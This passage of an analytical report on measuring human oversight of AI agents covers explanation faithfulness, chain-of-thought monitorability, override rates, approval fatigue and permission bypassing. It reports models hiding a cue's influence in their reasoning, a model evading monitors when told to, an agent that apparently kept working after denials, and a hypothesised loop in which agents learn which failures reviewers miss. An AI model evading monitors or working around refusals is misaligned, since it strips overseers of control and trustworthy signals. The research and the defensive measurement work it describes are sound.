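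*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) runs the test with both people and language models as predictors. They predict the model's answers first without its explanation and then with it, and the change in accuracy measures how much the explanation helped. If accuracy falls, the explanation misled them.

A raw difference is hard to compare across tasks, because someone who already predicts 95% of decisions can gain at most five points. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) therefore introduced the normalised simulatability gain, which divides the improvement by the room for improvement:

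gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If a reviewer predicts 70% of an agent's refund decisions without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 9 ÷ 30, or 30%.

Some researchers report how well an explanation predicts an agent's decisions as a measure of faithfulness, but an explanation can predict decisions well and still give the wrong reason for them. Suppose an agent approves refunds for long-standing customers but explains that it approves small amounts. If long-standing customers mostly ask for small refunds, the explanation will predict most of the agent's decisions correctly. When one of them asks for $2,000, the agent will approve the refund even though its explanation implies that it won't.

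An inconsistent agent also gets a low gain whatever its explanation contains. If it approves the same request 60% of the time, nobody can predict more than 60% of those decisions. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured this limit on seven sets of decisions, such as predicting diabetes from a patient's records. With other language models as the readers, the chains of thought of three small models gave gains of 30% to 38%, while a perfect reader could have reached 64% to 73%.

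The researchers then trained the models to use shorter reasoning, in 15 combinations of model and method. The gain fell significantly in 11 of them, and it tracked changes in consistency much more closely than changes in length. Before training, one model predicted diabetes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and for almost nobody else. After training, it predicted diabetes for 91% of those patients, about half of those with slightly raised glucose and a quarter of those with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented glucose as the main factor. The gain on this task fell from 77% to 12%, mainly because the model no longer followed its stated reason reliably.

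A good average gain can also hide failures on the most useful cases. When a small change to the patient's record changed the model's answer, the original models' reasoning made readers 2 to 3 points less accurate than without it. In one pair of patients who differed only in genetic risk, the model's reasoning discounted that risk, and all three readers wrongly predicted that the answer would stay the same. A team should score these cases separately, because reviewers most need to know what would make an agent change its decision.

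The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help prediction at all. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found useful predictive information in the explanations of every model it evaluated. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested two models' ordinary explanations on five language models acting as readers and found no benefit. Training the two models to explain themselves helped the weaker readers but hurt the stronger ones, because the new explanations contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. The paper suggests that the two studies' results may conflict because their tasks differed. Since the result also depends on the reader, a team should test explanations on people like its own reviewers.

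### Monitorability

Some organisations use a second model to read an agent's chain of thought and flag signs of trouble. The reasoning only needs to reveal what the monitor is looking for, not everything that drove the behaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers, proposes a way to score how well it does this, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues use the same framework.

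The score, called g-mean², is the rate at which the monitor flags cases that have the property, multiplied by the rate at which it clears cases that don't. A monitor that flags 80% of the first group and clears 90% of the second scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing. Flipping a coin for every case scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so a score above zero isn't necessarily better than guessing. The coin would score zero on Youden's J, the measure used earlier for reviewers.

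In tests with cues, the detection rate needs to be adjusted for approvals that the agent would have given without the cue. Suppose an agent approves 20 of every 100 requests without a cue and 50 with it. About 20 of those 50 approvals would have happened anyway, so a monitor that attributes only 30 of them to the cue could have found every real case.

Papers define monitorability in different ways, so their scores are often not comparable. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) uses accuracy, the probability that the monitor's verdict is right. If 2% of actions are faulty, a monitor that never flags anything is 98% accurate but has a g-mean² of zero. The paper also defines a monitor that sees only the prompt, which is a useful baseline because even when a monitor sees the reasoning, its verdicts may be based on the task alone.

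Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained models to reason briefly, and the models remained fairly easy to monitor. In one test, the cue was a user's opinion, given either as a summary or through raw material such as emails and browsing history. No trained model's monitorability fell by more than 0.08, even with reasoning up to 70% shorter. The test set comes from *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026), which found that faithfulness depends on where and how such cues arrive.

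Results were worse on medical questions, where the cue was a sentence claiming that most doctors or colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. Most of the trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but under the tightest length limit all three fell by more than 0.2, one of them from 0.87 to 0.62. One model often stopped mentioning the cue. Another still mentioned it, but more often described it as agreeing with a conclusion reached on medical grounds. Such descriptions rose from 11% to 37% of the answers that followed the cue. A keyword search would count these answers as acknowledging the cue, although their reasoning hides its influence. These were small models answering questions, so the figures may not hold for large agents.

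Monitorability can also change between versions of a product. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September, reports that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what appeared in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI bases this finding about monitoring largely on tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors. The overview also reports that Astra violated safety and security restrictions less often than Sol in OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Both findings come from the developer, and they show that a team can't infer one property from the other. After an upgrade, the team should measure the monitor's detection rate again, even if the new agent makes fewer mistakes.

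A low score doesn't show what has gone wrong. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a chain of five conditions, each with its own indicator. One condition is that the model needs written reasoning for complex tasks, and another is that the monitor catches the harm when it reads that reasoning. If several indicators fail together, the earliest one in the chain shows where monitoring first broke down. A team could then avoid buying a better monitor for an agent that does its reasoning without writing it down.

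### Reader satisfaction

Satisfaction is the easiest of the five properties to measure. On the System Usability Scale, people rate their agreement with ten alternately positive and negative statements from 1 to 5. The scorer subtracts 1 from each rating of a positive statement, subtracts each rating of a negative statement from 5, and multiplies the total by 2.5 to get a score from 0 to 100. *Measuring What Matters* puts the average across industries at 68. A shorter questionnaire, UMUX-Lite, covers only whether the system meets the user's needs and whether it is easy to use, so a team can repeat it after each explanation.

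Both questionnaires rate a whole product, so a team that wants to evaluate its explanations needs to ask users directly whether they are clear. *Measuring What Matters* adds a behavioural measure, the explanation engagement rate, which is how often users read, expand or interact with an explanation. It also warns that a home-search product could score 82 for usability while encouraging buyers to accept recommendations they should have questioned. In the Microsoft study of a web agent, people using the redesigned interface grew more confident in their wrong verdicts but did not find more errors.

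### Explanations that make wrong answers more convincing

Someone reviewing an agent's refund decision needs to know whether that decision is right. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) uses "verifiability" for whether an explanation helps a person check this, and separates it from simulatability, which concerns the model's behaviour on other inputs. The paper cites several studies, published between 2021 and 2025, in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often whether or not it was correct.

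MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social innovations, took part in a field experiment on AI recommendations. According to a seminar notice from UMass, 72 experts and 156 community screeners assessed 48 entries to a 2024 health challenge, producing 3,002 screener-entry pairs. Some worked without AI recommendations, while the others saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, either by itself or with a written explanation.

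Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes what appear to be the final results. The researchers compared the screeners' decisions with those of four human experts. Only recommendations without explanations brought the screeners' decisions closer to the experts'. Explanations made screeners more willing to follow the model when it recommended rejection, so they rejected more entries that the experts thought worth keeping. They also passed fewer entries that the experts would have rejected.

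Screeners agreed with the model about 75% of the time when they saw its recommendation, with or without an explanation, and 54% of the time when they didn't see it. The explanations changed the quality of the decisions, but this was visible only in a comparison with the experts, not in the override rate.

The explanations suppressed what the researchers call "productive overrides." iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a productive override as a person correctly identifying a flawed recommendation. A team can measure these by calculating the catch rate, which is the number of productive overrides divided by the number of flawed recommendations.

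Okoone is a consultancy summarising other people's research, and its account gives no error rates, so the size of the effect is unclear. The experts' votes are only a benchmark, because nobody yet knows which entries would have succeeded. Screening innovations also leaves more room for persuasion than checking whether a refund went to the right card.

People can also override good advice. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* draws on Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of 106 human–AI experiments, which found that people working with an AI often perform worse than the AI alone. When the AI is more accurate than the person, its advice usually improves the person's decisions but doesn't make them as accurate as the AI's. In-Mind attributes this to people overriding the AI when it is right, because they underestimate it and feel a need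 to contribute.

Persuasive explanations might reduce that loss. If the AI is right 90% of the time, making people accept all its answers would improve their average accuracy, but they would catch none of its mistakes. So average accuracy is a poor test of explanations for an agent whose mistakes are rare but serious. The experiments In-Mind describes also cover single judgments, such as reading a scan or screening a bag, rather than long tasks in which an agent acts.

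*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to avoid persuasion altogether. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides when they disagree. The researchers simulated this procedure using judgments that people had already made without AI help. They compared it with 16 conditions, covering 50,390 decisions, from earlier experiments in which people saw the AI's advice with an explanation. The procedure was more accurate in 11 conditions, about equally accurate in two and less accurate in three. In all three of the less accurate cases, people were trying to spot fake hotel reviews and did little better than chance on their own.

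However, the procedure has a serious weakness for oversight. In a wider comparison without explanations, it did better than AI advice when the AI was right but about 12 percentage points worse when the AI was wrong. It did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time, whereas people who saw the advice themselves kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. A team that mainly wants to stop faulty actions could therefore stop fewer of them by switching to this procedure. Judging by these datasets, the team would also need a second person for 22% to 49% of cases.

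### When explanations help

Explanations did help in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The AI alone answered 60% of them correctly. Participants saw its answer in one of four forms.

| What participants saw | Agreed with correct AI answers | Recovered from wrong AI answers |
|---|---|---|
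| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer with a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

With the language model's explanations, people accepted more of the AI's correct answers and recovered from more of its wrong ones. Weighting the two rates by the AI's 60% accuracy gives about 73% correct overall, compared with about 49% for people who saw only the answer. Participants also rated these explanations highest for understanding, clarity and trust, so higher satisfaction went with better performance on this task. People still failed to recover from more than half of the AI's mistakes.

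One likely reason for the good result is that an LSAT question contains the material needed to check an argument about it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes supporting research by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who found that explanations can stop people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions, but only when the explanations make checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting the AI. A paragraph defending a refund doesn't do this because the reviewer still has to look up the order, but linking the refund to the receipt and the relevant line of the policy might.

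Coding agents' reports could include similar links. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking each claim about an outcome to the action that verified it. "All tests pass" would link to the test run, and the interface would mark the claim if no such run existed. The links are easy to check, and this approach would have exposed the false claim in their sample. They haven't tested whether it improves reviewers' decisions.

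Another approach is to make people think before they accept the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues called such measures cognitive forcing functions, and *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* reports that they reduced acceptance of wrong answers but often lowered usability and satisfaction. A team that judged them by satisfaction might therefore drop them. *Justified or Just Convincing?* raises the more serious problem that they reduce overreliance without improving appropriate reliance. People may become more reluctant to accept any advice, right or wrong.

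A team can find out which of these effects its explanations have by including them in a planted-error test. It would show reviewers the explanation in a random subset of cases, then compare the catch rate and the false override rate with and without it. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 500 are faulty. Without explanations, reviewers catch 60% of the faulty actions and wrongly stop 10% of the sound ones. With explanations, they catch 50% and wrongly stop 4%. The explanations would prevent 570 unnecessary stops, but 50 more faulty actions would get through. That could be acceptable for an agent that drafts emails but not for one that sends payments.

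## Reading a change in the override rate

Suppose an agent's override rate falls from 6.8% to 3.9% in six months. At the start, 10% of its proposed actions were faulty, and reviewers stopped half of those and 2% of the sound ones. Reviewers may be as vigilant as before, with only 4% of proposed actions now faulty. Or the agent may be unchanged and reviewers may have become careless, so that they now stop only a quarter of the faulty actions and 1.6% of the sound ones. Both give a rate of 3.9%. But out of every 10,000 proposed actions, the number of faulty ones that reviewers approve falls from 500 to 200 in the first case and rises to 750 in the second.

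### Rival causes

A better agent and less careful reviewers are only two of the possible causes of a fall. Each cause leaves different evidence.

| Cause of a falling rate | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| The agent makes fewer mistakes | A blind audit of proposed actions finds fewer faults, and reviewers catch planted errors as often as before |
| Reviewers pay less attention | They catch fewer planted errors of the same difficulty |
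| The agent gets easier tasks | The rate holds steady within each type of task |
| Users switch approvals off | The agent takes as many actions but shows fewer prompts |
| People correct the agent earlier or later | Rejected plans, changes to standing instructions or later reversals increase |
| Managers discourage overrides | The fall starts with a new target, and reviewers object to more actions when they judge them anonymously |

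A rising rate can be equally misleading.

| Cause of a rising rate | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| The agent makes more mistakes | A blind audit finds more faults |
| Reviewers check more closely | They catch more planted errors |
| Reviewers become overcautious | They stop more planted sound actions without catching more errors |
| The agent gets harder tasks | The rate holds steady within each type of task |
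| Software approves the routine actions | Prompts fall sharply, but the number of overrides hardly changes |
| Reviewers have just seen a failure | The rise follows the incident and then fades |
| The agent retries what someone refused | Several denials in one session concern the same goal |

Several causes can affect the override rate at once. For example, a new model often arrives with a new approval screen. A team therefore needs planted-error and audit results from before the change, because it can't measure reviewers' earlier attention afterwards.

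### When the mix of actions changes

Suppose an agent proposes 900 routine actions and 100 risky ones in a month. Reviewers override 1% of the routine actions (9) and 20% of the risky ones (20), so the overall rate is 2.9%. The team then starts approving routine actions automatically. Reviewers now see only the 100 risky actions and still override 20 of them, so the rate rises to 20% even though the agent hasn't changed. The nine routine actions they would have overridden now go ahead, and the new rate doesn't count them.

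Growth in routine actions can hide a decline in the quality of the agent's work. Suppose the team keeps every prompt, and the next month brings 4,900 routine actions and 100 risky ones. Reviewers override 2% of the routine actions and 25% of the risky ones, so both rates have gone up. But the overall rate has fallen to 2.5% (123 out of 5,000).

To remove this effect, the team can apply the new rates to the old mix of actions. That gives 18 overrides (2% of 900) plus 25 (25% of 100), so the adjusted rate is 43 out of 1,000, or 4.3%. This works only if the team sorts actions into the same groups in both months.

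### How users leave the count

Many users of coding agents have stopped answering some or all permission prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. That share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users have a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% have one allowing anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly the same in practice. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. 62% of users had at some point clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that bypasses permissions, and 25% of interactive sessions started in that mode.

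These are again the vendor's own figures, but they are records of what people did, so they don't depend on users' memories. They also limit what we can conclude from the 3% rejection rate for Claude Code's prompts, which covers only the prompts that users still see.

When developers bypass permission prompts, they no longer count toward the team's override rate, and the effect depends on how often they denied prompts before. Suppose ten developers each answer 100 prompts a month. Five deny 5% of them and five deny 1%, so the overall rate is 3%. If the five who deny least start bypassing prompts, the rate rises to 5%. If instead the five who deny most get tired of the prompts and bypass them, it falls to 1%.

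Auto mode, which replaces most prompts with an automated check, creates another break in the data. Claude Code returns to manual approval when the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Many of the remaining prompts therefore come from sessions where the check has repeatedly blocked the agent's actions as dangerous. Users will probably deny a larger share of these prompts, even if the agent is no worse than before. A team that adopts auto mode should start a new data series on that date.

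### What developers report about their oversight

Interviews can show why people override less, but not how common each reason is. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who used coding agents at least weekly. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result, but rarely watched the agent while it worked.

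Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that developers skipped live monitoring because they had already divided the work into small tasks. A low interruption rate could then mean they had moved their oversight to the planning stage. But the interviews took place in July and August 2025, so this explanation may not hold for agents that now work for hours.

How closely the developers reviewed code depended on what it was for. One read and approved every line of code that had to fit into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. A team that moves from maintaining a product to building prototypes could therefore see fewer overrides without any change in the agent's quality. Some developers also treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done, so they could miss places where the work departed from the plan.

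*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, followed by a survey of 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. The respondents were volunteers, many recruited through social media, and people may not notice or admit how little they read.

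Interviewees said familiarity and deadlines made them check less. One stopped caring about permission requests because similar ones kept appearing. Another said they had three hours to deliver something and read none of the code. Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. A permission system that learns from a rushed user's clicks could grant standing permission for actions the user never considered.

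Denials can also fall because the agent stops asking for permission. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. It may have found an acceptable alternative, or it may have reached the forbidden result another way. The override log would look the same in both cases, so someone has to check what the agent did after the last denial.

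### Lapses that reviewers don't notice

Some reviewers can't report a loss of attention because they don't notice it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) began with interviews of 12 regular users of generative AI. Several realized only after something went wrong that they hadn't been checking properly, such as when an AI cited an article that didn't exist. Others had chosen to check less because the task was unimportant. The paper's abstract mentions only the first group.

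In the experiment that followed, 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect, which the visible checks missed, and in the last two it had a defect that made the checks fail. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

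In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required check, but in 23 of these they only did something generic, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In five others, a participant produced output that revealed the defect but didn't recognise what it meant. Counting the tests and follow-up questions in a log would therefore overstate how well people were checking.

The catch rate can also change quickly while the agent stays the same. Participants saw their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They did extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks were relevant to the task. Learning could explain part of the rise. Suspicion could too, since one participant began to expect a trap.

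A visible failure may have a shorter effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the difference as suggestive. It is still a reason to wait before interpreting a rise in the override rate after an incident, because reviewers may soon return to their usual habits.

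The experiment also shows how easily a team could mistake a change in the difficulty of planted errors for a change in reviewers' attention. Participants fixed 75% of the silent defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. Teams that compare monthly catch rates should plant errors of similar difficulty each time, or rotate the same set among different reviewers.

### Fatigue and habituation

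Reviewers who approve too readily may be fatigued or habituated. Fatigue comes from prolonged effort and should ease with rest. Habituation is a weaker response to something a person has seen many times, so a habituated reviewer could return from lunch and still click through a familiar prompt. The fall in catches after 50 prompts in Anthropic's experiment could reflect either, because by then reviewers had both worked longer and seen more prompts.

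In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) tested for decision fatigue in 231,076 calls handled by 174 nurses on a Swedish medical advice line. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before they saw the data. They expected tired nurses to take shortcuts, either by giving their usual urgency rating for that type of call or by rating calls as more urgent to be safe.

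One comparison used the early afternoon, when the morning and afternoon shifts overlapped and took calls from the same queue. The morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and the afternoon nurses for 0.6 hours. The odds of giving the usual rating were 7% higher for the morning nurses, with a 95% interval from 6% lower to 20% higher. Their urgency ratings were only about 0.05 standard deviations higher. A second comparison, of calls before and after breaks, found small differences in the opposite direction to the prediction. In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

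Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m. and 19.3% at around 6 p.m. Andersson and colleagues think this rise probably reflects the kinds of calls that come in at different times, and factors such as the opening hours of local clinics. A simpler analysis would have made it look like an effect of fatigue. Override rates plotted by time of day have the same weakness, because an agent may do different work in the evening.

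The study is limited evidence about people who review agents' actions. It measured changes in ratings but not whether the ratings were right, and nobody asked the nurses how tired they were. Each caller was also a new person with a new problem, whereas permission prompts often look almost identical.

Other research does report fatigue. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts that found lower accuracy when financial analysts issued many in a day. Andersson and colleagues object that most studies in this field analyze existing data without preregistration, which makes it easy to find a pattern and attribute it to fatigue.

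Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed how 112 primary care clinicians responded to about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one of them. For each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated earlier ones for the same patient, acceptance was 10% lower. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no clear difference.

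Simple familiarity didn't explain the results either, because acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. However, Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Their own study compared clinicians but didn't change the alerts each one received, so other differences between the clinicians could explain part of the pattern. Dismissing a reminder corresponds to approving an agent's action without reading it, so the "override rate" in medical studies rises when attention falls.

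WorkOS's *Approval fatigue is agent governance's next attack surface* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells access-control software, applies the nurse study to agents. It argues that people develop a habit of approving when requests are frequent and similar, rather than simply running out of judgement. The nurse study is consistent with this but doesn't test it. The post also warns that attackers can exploit the habit by making an agent send rapid requests or hide a dangerous action among harmless ones. If prompts surge while denials fall, the team should consider an attack as well as inattentive reviewers.

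A team can use planted errors to test fatigue and repetition separately. To test for fatigue, it would compare catch rates just before and just after a break. To test for repetition, it would compare catch rates after a run of near-identical requests and after a varied run at the same point in the shift. If the catch rate recovers after breaks, fatigue is the likelier cause. If it is higher after varied runs, the team would do better to remove repetitive prompts.

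### Whether long use weakens reviewers' skills

A decline over months or years could also come from supervisors losing skill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising agents weakens the skills that supervision needs. People who delegate a task practise it less and have fewer occasions to look for evidence or question a conclusion. Over time they become worse at spotting an unusual error, and newcomers may never learn to. The argument extends what Lisanne Bainbridge called the irony of automation in 1983, which is that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails.

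Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents, because a search user evaluates a document, while an agent's supervisor has to follow a plan as it unfolds and authorise its steps. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because using an explanation well takes the same critical skills that are in decline.

Their paper argues from earlier research and contains no new measurements of agent reviewers. Some of its evidence on coding agents comes from interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, which Passi also worked on, so the two papers aren't independent support for the claim. In those interviews, one developer struggled to change a font size in code an agent had written. That shows unfamiliarity with that particular code, which can make review harder even for someone whose general skills are intact.

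The nurse study compared nurses who differed in hours worked that day. Any skill they had lost over several years would have affected both groups, so the study doesn't refute the argument. It does weaken the case for one remedy Mitchell and colleagues propose, enforced breaks to keep long sessions from wearing down judgement. Their proposal that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI doesn't depend on fatigue.

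*Looks Fine to Me* partly supports the idea that override rates can fall because people lose skill as they use agents. Advanced Python programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%, so people who lost skill would probably catch fewer. But participants with more experience of AI agents did no worse than others. With only 36 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and frequent users may have been more skilled to begin with.

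Skill loss among agent reviewers is therefore plausible but unproven. A team could test for it by having reviewers complete some tasks without the agent every few months and comparing their results with those of similar staff who don't use the agent. If the reviewers' unaided work gets worse along with their catch rate, they may be losing skill. If only the catch rate falls, inattention is more likely.

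### Rewarding a low rate

Once people are rewarded for a low override rate, they have reasons to lower it without improving the agent. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measures of oversight are subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the rate could approve a doubtful refund and correct it later in the payment system, where the agent's log doesn't record the change. She could also type an objection into the chat instead of pressing "deny".

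A vendor can lower the override rate by adding approval prompts that nobody would refuse. In the earlier example, reviewers overrode 29 of 1,000 actions. If the vendor also makes the agent ask permission for 1,000 harmless file reads, the rate falls from 2.9% to about 1.5%. A contract that paid a bonus for any rate below 2% would reward this change, even though the extra prompts could make reviewers less attentive.

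The problem could also affect the agent's training. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries and developers treat those approvals as evidence of good work. Training on them would favour agents that are good at winning approval, and an agent might learn which failures its reviewers tend to miss. Mitchell and colleagues give no data showing that this has happened in a deployed agent, but the risk is a reason to check approvals against an independent audit before using them for training.

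Rewarding a high override rate wouldn't solve the problem, because reviewers could reach the target by overriding sound actions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and choosing reviewers who don't benefit when an action goes through. They also caution that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance.

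If overrides fall after a new target takes effect, the team can ask the same reviewers to judge a sample of their old cases again, anonymously and with no consequences for pay. If the reviewers now object to many actions they approved at the time, they probably saw the faults and chose not to record them. If they miss the same faults again, the target is less likely to be the cause of the fall.

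## Whether the measures predict harm

Even if an organisation stops rewarding low override rates and keeps its mix of tasks steady, it may still not know whether the rate predicts future harm. It would need evidence from many organisations on whether those with few overrides, quick understanding of agents' actions or good explanations had fewer serious accidents than the rest once their agents took on more work.

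### What a predictive test needs

To test whether the measures predict harm, researchers would follow many deployments of agents. They would record the override rate, or either of the other measures, during one period and count serious harms in a later one.

To test whether a measure predicts harm, researchers have to record it before the harm occurs, because harm also changes the measure. Suppose an agent sends a large payment to the wrong account, and reviewers then deny more requests for a few weeks. Researchers who compared overrides and accidents over the same months would see both rise, and could mistake the reviewers' reaction to the accident for a warning of it.

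Testing whether the measures predict harm requires a count of harm from a source other than the reviewers, such as customer complaints, bank records or a security team. It also requires data from many deployments, because reviewers at one company share the same managers, software and agent. If one company's override rate and accident count both fall in a year, a new model or a quieter season could explain both declines, even if the log contains many thousands of decisions.

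Researchers also have to adjust for exposure, which is how much the agent does, and for how risky its tasks are. A common way to do both is Poisson regression, a statistical model for counts of events:

log(expected harms) = log(number of actions) + a + b × override rate + c × task risk

The first term on the right makes expected harm double when the number of actions doubles. The constant a sets the overall level of harm, and c is the effect of riskier tasks. The test concerns b, the effect of the override rate. If b is zero, two deployments with equally risky tasks have the same expected harm per action, whatever their override rates. If b is 0.1, each extra percentage point of overrides is associated with about 10% more harm.

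Leaving out task risk could reverse the result. The table gives invented figures for four deployments of equal size.

| Agent's task | Override rate | Serious harms later, per million actions |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting emails | 1% | 4 |
| Drafting emails | 3% | 2 |
| Sending payments | 6% | 20 |
| Sending payments | 10% | 12 |

For each task, the deployment with more overrides had less harm. Across both tasks, the two deployments with the most overrides had more than five times as much harm as the other two. Reviewers override payments more because payments are riskier, so comparing deployments without separating the tasks makes a low override rate look safe.

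How often agents cause harm can depend much more on the setting than on the model. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt incidents involving agents, each in its own environment, and tested models in them. Differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variance in how often agents caused harm, while differences between models explained 2%. Small details of the setting also mattered. In one set of sessions, the five models caused harm 85% to 98% of the time. Adding a note about the hazard lowered this to 58% to 82%, and harm fell for all five models when the note also stated the consequence. A neutral note of the same length made little difference.

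The researchers chose situations where an agent had already gone wrong, so models may differ more in ordinary work. Even so, if a company compared two deployments without adjusting for their settings, any differences it found could reflect the settings much more than the agents or their reviewers.

Collections of incidents can help researchers decide what to adjust for. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorted 695 documented incidents into 12 kinds of failure and found every kind at both autonomy levels it compared. Autonomy affected the form of the failure, how far it spread and whether anyone could undo it. According to the paper, what users can see, stop and undo depends on how an organisation sets up the agent, not only on the model, so a predictive test should record those settings too. But because a list of incidents leaves out deployments where nothing went wrong, it can't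 show whether override rates were lower before the accidents than elsewhere.

### The nearest evidence from agents

No published study of AI agents seems to meet all these requirements. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe most research on human oversight as either conceptual or limited to controlled studies that use artificial checking tasks and proxy measures. Young published his thresholds for AI adoption so that others could test them. He states that they still need validation against real outcomes, but those outcomes would concern adoption rather than harm.

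The closest evidence comes from software development, because code repositories record later repairs. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone reviews before merging them into a project. Of the agents' merged pull requests, 4.5% needed a verified fix within 30 days, about 1.6 times the rate for people's pull requests. In aggregate, the signals available at merging differed only slightly between pull requests that later needed a fix and those that didn't.

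The content of the code was a modest predictor of later changes, somewhat better than information about the review process, which was a poor one. The paper cites a model by Rahman and Shihab that used the code's content and had an AUC of 0.671. Given one pull request that people later modified and one that they didn't, the model would rank the modified one as more likely to change about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Later fixes are an imperfect measure of harm, though, because they are usually minor and defects that nobody notices are never fixed.

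*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) shows how easily exposure can mislead. It examined whether lenient review at one company was letting more faulty AI-written code through. When comparing pull requests by the same author in the same month, it found that authors opened a bug fix within seven days 5.3 percentage points more often after an AI-written pull request than after others. They also opened a pull request for a new feature 4.8 points more often. Faulty code shouldn't cause people to write new features, so the additional bug fixes may not be evidence of poor code.

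The researchers used new features as a placebo outcome, which should not change if defects were the problem. The effects on fixes and new features differed by only 0.3 points (p = 0.78), so the pull request authors were busier in general, not especially with repairs. The result is tentative because the researchers counted any fix by the same author in the same repository, whether or not it repaired the earlier code. This also explains how a fix could follow 45.5% of pull requests within a week, when *Who Finishes the Job?* found verified fixes for only 4.5% within a month.

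In *SWE-chat*, Baumann and colleagues divided coding work by how much of it the agent wrote, which allows a direct comparison between overrides and security vulnerabilities, a possible source of harm. Users pushed back after about 46% of prompts whether they shared the coding with the agent or relied on it completely, and interruptions varied only from 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. But code written entirely by the agent introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, compared with 0.15 for shared work and 0.12 for code written only by people.

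In this comparison, override rates were similar across the three styles of work despite a threefold difference in vulnerabilities. Users may have objected just as often but to other things, such as features that didn't work. The groups also differed in projects and probably in programming skill, and attackers may never exploit most of the vulnerabilities. The comparison doesn't cover many deployments, but it is a clear example of similar override rates alongside different risks.

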